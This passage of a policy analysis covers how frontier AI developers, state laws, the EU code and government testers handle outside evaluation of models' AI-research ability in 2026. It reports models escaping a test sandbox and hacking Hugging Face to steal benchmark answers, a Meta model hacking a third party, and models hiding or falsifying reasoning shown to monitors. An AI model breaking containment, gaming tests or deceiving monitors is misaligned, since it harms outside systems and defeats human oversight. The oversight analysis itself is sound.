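The public waits about two months for an equally good model, judging by the recent pace, which is the better guide to the wait. The old pace shows how much progress the lead represents by earlier standards.

The smaller figure comes from two internal models that have the same dates as public ones on METR's chart. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. This comparison measures the lead just after a public release, while Brinton's average also includes the weeks when staff had a new model and the public still had the old one. The lead therefore probably rises and falls with each release, and could be well above 5 points shortly before one.

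Both calculations count an internal model from the date when most employees could use it. If a small research team had it earlier, the real lead was longer. The index is also imprecise, although errors that affect all models alike would not change the difference between them. The calculation covers only Anthropic up to late September, so it leaves out OpenAI and models that either company built later in the autumn.

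### How the companies responded in 2026

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model caused serious harm during a test. OpenAI disclosed that the model and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken out of a locked-down test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*). A test at the unreleased model's launch would have come too late to prevent this.

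According to Nolan, critics complained in February that OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally without the protections against misalignment that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The models in the July incident reportedly worked alone for days. Only OpenAI could see how it was using these models, so outsiders could not easily check whether it followed the rule.

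OpenAI changed course in August. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. On the 18th, in a statement on pacing development, it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

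The new safeguards apply while OpenAI is still training and testing a model. OpenAI previously did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

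These measures deal with the timing problem better than a test at release because they apply from the start. But they are designed to catch misbehaviour, and a model could follow every rule and still speed up research faster than the company could adapt its safeguards. OpenAI attributed the pause to cybersecurity and alignment, not to faster research. Outsiders also had no part in deciding when work could resume.

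Cotra notes that Anthropic also slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Even so, *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They had written about intelligence explosions with staff from both companies.

By November, the companies' own staff had doubts too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.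 Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how widespread or well founded these fears are. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the problem is serious. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to put more security in place.

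### If a model is never released

If a company decides not to release a model, a pre-release test may never be due. Google's full assessment, for example, is due only before external deployment, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't promise outside tests of their internal models. This is already a practical problem, since Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger model known as "Model 2".

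Withholding a model also prevents outsiders from gathering evidence about it later. The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, for instance, covers public models. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. Nobody could repeat that experiment on a secret model without the developer's help. Reviewers would also lack experience from public use, which helped to reassure METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

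A company can conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, keep using it for research, and face less outside scrutiny than if it had judged the model safe. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't reduce the danger from automated research unless the company also limits its own use of the model.

Several people want to close this gap by restricting internal use. Dario Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposing that a model be available to the public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their research.

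In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the argument that a company that isn't confident enough to release a powerful model should not let it improve itself, because release, though risky, is the less risky of the two.

For some dangers, public release may be riskier than internal use. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe if the public had it, even if a small, closely watched research team could use it safely. Public access would also let competitors use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this help to competitors plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits are greater. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

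Amodei's version avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require release. It would also leave much more time for outside testing. METR had ten business days (two weeks) to test Claude Opus 5.5, while even a 60-day wait would allow more than eight weeks. But neither a waiting period nor a public release guarantees that anyone competent will test the model's AI research ability.

### Why developers limit outside tests

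Developers seldom explain why a particular model had no outside test, and OpenAI gives no reason in the self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November study was that the details could help competitors. That would be a weak reason to refuse a test, because a tester can measure how well a model does research tasks without learning how the company trained it.

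Security is a more serious concern. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system over the internet because an independent testing company had made a configuration error. Each outside tester adds another place where such an error can happen. But keeping tests inside the company is not a reliable protection either, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Having testers work on the developer's systems under its monitoring, as METR now does at Anthropic, reduces the danger but makes the testers more dependent on the developer.

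OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5.5 for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging despite the short time before launch, and nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model before release. When employees use a model for weeks before launch, the company can also let outside testers start when they do.

The shortage of qualified testers is the hardest constraint to remove quickly. METR, a small organisation, took part in every confirmed test in the table. Cotra lists limited capacity as one reason outside investigations cannot publish all their evidence. She also thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so hiring more testers would not be enough. Companies would also have to publish more evidence.

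There are so few outside testers that it matters which models they test. A two-week test of AI research ability would be most useful just before a company's staff start using a much stronger model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

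## Legal duties and government testers

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires an outsider to test a model's AI research capability before release. The European Union comes closest, with a code of practice under which companies are expected to get an independent evaluation of the risk of losing control of a model. The American and British governments test some models by agreement with the companies, but mostly for cyber and biological dangers.

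| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Role of outside evaluators | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Developer must disclose how far it involved them | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | State attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
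| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Must audit the developer's compliance every year | State attorney general; up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Expected to evaluate the model, with exceptions | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
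| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Pledged to check the company's controls | None |

### State laws

California's act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they manage the risks of internal use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that involved none can comply by disclosing that.

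Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty doesn't depend on a release, so it can cover the months when only a company's staff have a model. But the company writes the assessment itself, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

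The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a company could double its pace of progress without creating a catastrophic risk under the act, unless the speed made one of the listed incidents more likely.

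The act may have a greater effect on promises that companies already make. The California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model for AI research capability, California can fine it for not doing so. The possibility of a fine makes such promises somewhat more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

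Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny. It became the first state to require annual independent audits when its governor signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Legislators amended the bill to clarify who can conduct audits, what they should include and how to protect proprietary information, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

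These audits check compliance, so an auditor could confirm, without ever using the model, that a developer had run all the tests in its framework. If the framework promised no outside test of AI research capability, the absence of one would not be a violation.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

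Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code lists models that autonomously create or improve AI among the possible sources of loss of control, so it covers automated research only as a possible cause of another risk. It has no threshold for how much a model may speed up research.

For each of these risks, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. A company does not need an outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also does not need one if it started looking early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

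The exception for similar models should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, because that model is more capable than its predecessors. The exception for a failed search is more troubling. METR has taken part in every recorded outside test of AI research capability since mid-2025, so a company could plausibly report that no qualified evaluator was available.

A company could also satisfy the code without an outside test of research ability, because the code requires the evaluation to address loss of control as a whole. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5, for example, were directly relevant to loss of control but did not measure research ability.

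The public can't easily tell how companies apply these rules. Signatories send their full model reports to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The full reports might therefore include outside tests that have no public record.

The Commission has stronger powers than any American state. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and have independent experts evaluate it. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, a Commission fine of 3% would be $900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

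However, the Commission needs to know when something has gone wrong. The act requires developers to report serious incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on a definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May 2026. It has not disclosed whether it reported a model's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If companies can doubt that they must report attacks on outside systems, they are even less likely to think they must report that their research has sped up.

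### OpenAI's legal framework and its voluntary one

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's act and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

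| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A separate category | Part of loss of control |
| Highest level | Fully automated AI research, or a sustained fivefold pace of progress | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and able to evade human control without reliable detection |
| Development at the highest level | Must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
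| Outside evaluators | For deeper testing, when available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal use | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight |

OpenAI included its concern about self-improvement in the legal framework but left out the measures specific to it. None of the three levels for loss of control mentions how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers or how fast AI is improving. The middle level describes a model that does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors of its chain of thought. If a model must meet both criteria, one that tripled the pace of research but was easy to monitor would stay below the middle level, though OpenAI could rate it High for self-improvement in its voluntary framework.

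OpenAI also states that the levels for loss of control "remain exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. This exception is puzzling because the levels include no separate test for self-improvement.

OpenAI says it has two documents because the voluntary one should advance the science of risk management and keep up with its changing practices. A company that had to write every experimental idea into a legal document might stop experimenting. But separating the documents also leaves OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, outside the one that California can enforce. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of the Preparedness Framework, and a similar dispute today would be harder to turn into a legal case if only the voluntary framework contained the relevant promise.

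The legal framework does commit OpenAI to updating its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reason to believe that its argument about risk no longer holds, for instance because "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Giving an existing model much more of the company's research to do could be such a change. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

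OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which could include independent evaluations, tests of safeguards or opinions for its Safety Advisory Group. The EU code sets higher expectations, so a European regulator might hold the company to a duty that its public summary does not mention.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

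The accord calls for internal controls on models, a team inside each company to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The outsider would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The controls should apply during both training and deployment, so the pledge covers models that the public cannot use. The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as examples of what the controls should cover, but doesn't name automated AI research.

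An auditor could therefore fulfil the pledge by confirming that a company's monitoring works, without measuring how good its models are at research. A company could also choose an auditor who knows a lot about corporate controls but little about AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord formalises industry self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

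The pledge still has some value because it publicly commits Google, Meta and xAI, which had not promised outside testing in their own frameworks, to some kind of outside assessment. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. But the pledge sets no deadline and no duty to publish, so outsiders will find it hard to show that any company has broken it.

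### The comparison with bank supervisors

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei (2026) had asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that METR now has at Anthropic. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. He also called on governments to require such access at other companies, citing bank supervisors as a precedent.

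The comparison describes well where the evaluators would sit, but it overstates their power. American bank examiners work for public agencies that have the legal power to see a bank's records, order it to stop an unsafe practice and remove its executives. The agencies usually keep their findings about individual banks secret, because they can act on them without public support. METR has no such powers, so it depends on publication, which Anthropic's redactions limited in the November study.

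Gyges thought that presenting METR as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight. This seems too harsh, since Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which a company trying to avoid oversight is unlikely to do. But a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would not by itself make the evaluators supervisors. They would also need a right to see what they ask for, and someone would need the power to act on their findings.

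In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead may gain from rules that hold everyone to the current pace. This is a reason to have someone else write the rules, although it doesn't show that the proposed rules are bad.

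### Government testers

The main US government tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI so it could assess their capabilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Britain's AI Security Institute also needs companies' consent to test their models before release.

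Both governments have shown that they can test AI research capability. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. In one set of tasks, a model had to make a machine learning system faster or better. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 does not report that either government tested the model for AI research capability.

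American policy has since moved further towards cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days and a classified process for benchmarking them. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), emphasises models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order specifies that the scheme is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Fortune, 2026).

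The administration reviewed the scheme's detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in early August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping test questions about hacking secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model on them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who has to submit a model, when, and what happens if it does badly.

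It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. According to the Center for American Progress, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. After seeing this, other companies may not feel free to refuse a test.

During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access, according to a second article by Fortune (2026), which noted that earlier proposals had often neglected internal use. These restrictions could matter for AI research even if the tests don't cover it. If the access limits applied to research use, they would work like a short version of the waiting period that Amodei has proposed.

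The benefit would depend on when the 30 days began. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. A review in the last 30 of those days would have left the staff 12 days of unrestricted use beforehand. If staff had used a model for six months, a review just before launch would come after five months of research. A model the company never released might not be reviewed.

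### Proposals for compulsory testing

Both leading developers have asked for federal rules. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire external evaluators and disclose the results. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. Anthropic also suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. In every arrangement METR has worked under, the company chose its evaluator, a weakness this system would remove.

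Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to his list of principles for legislation in November. A speed limit would make measuring the acceleration of AI research a legal matter. If a company had to slow down after crossing a threshold, it would have a strong financial motive to dispute any estimate as uncertain as METR's.

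OpenAI argued in its own proposal that governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI through democratic processes. A commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits can't begin until other things are in place.

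There is no agreed way to measure how much AI accelerates AI research, and too few people can do the measuring. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop guidelines for automated AI research and the technical capacity to verify that others follow them. It also reports that in July over 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies urged the US government to develop the means to pace automated research in coordination with other countries.
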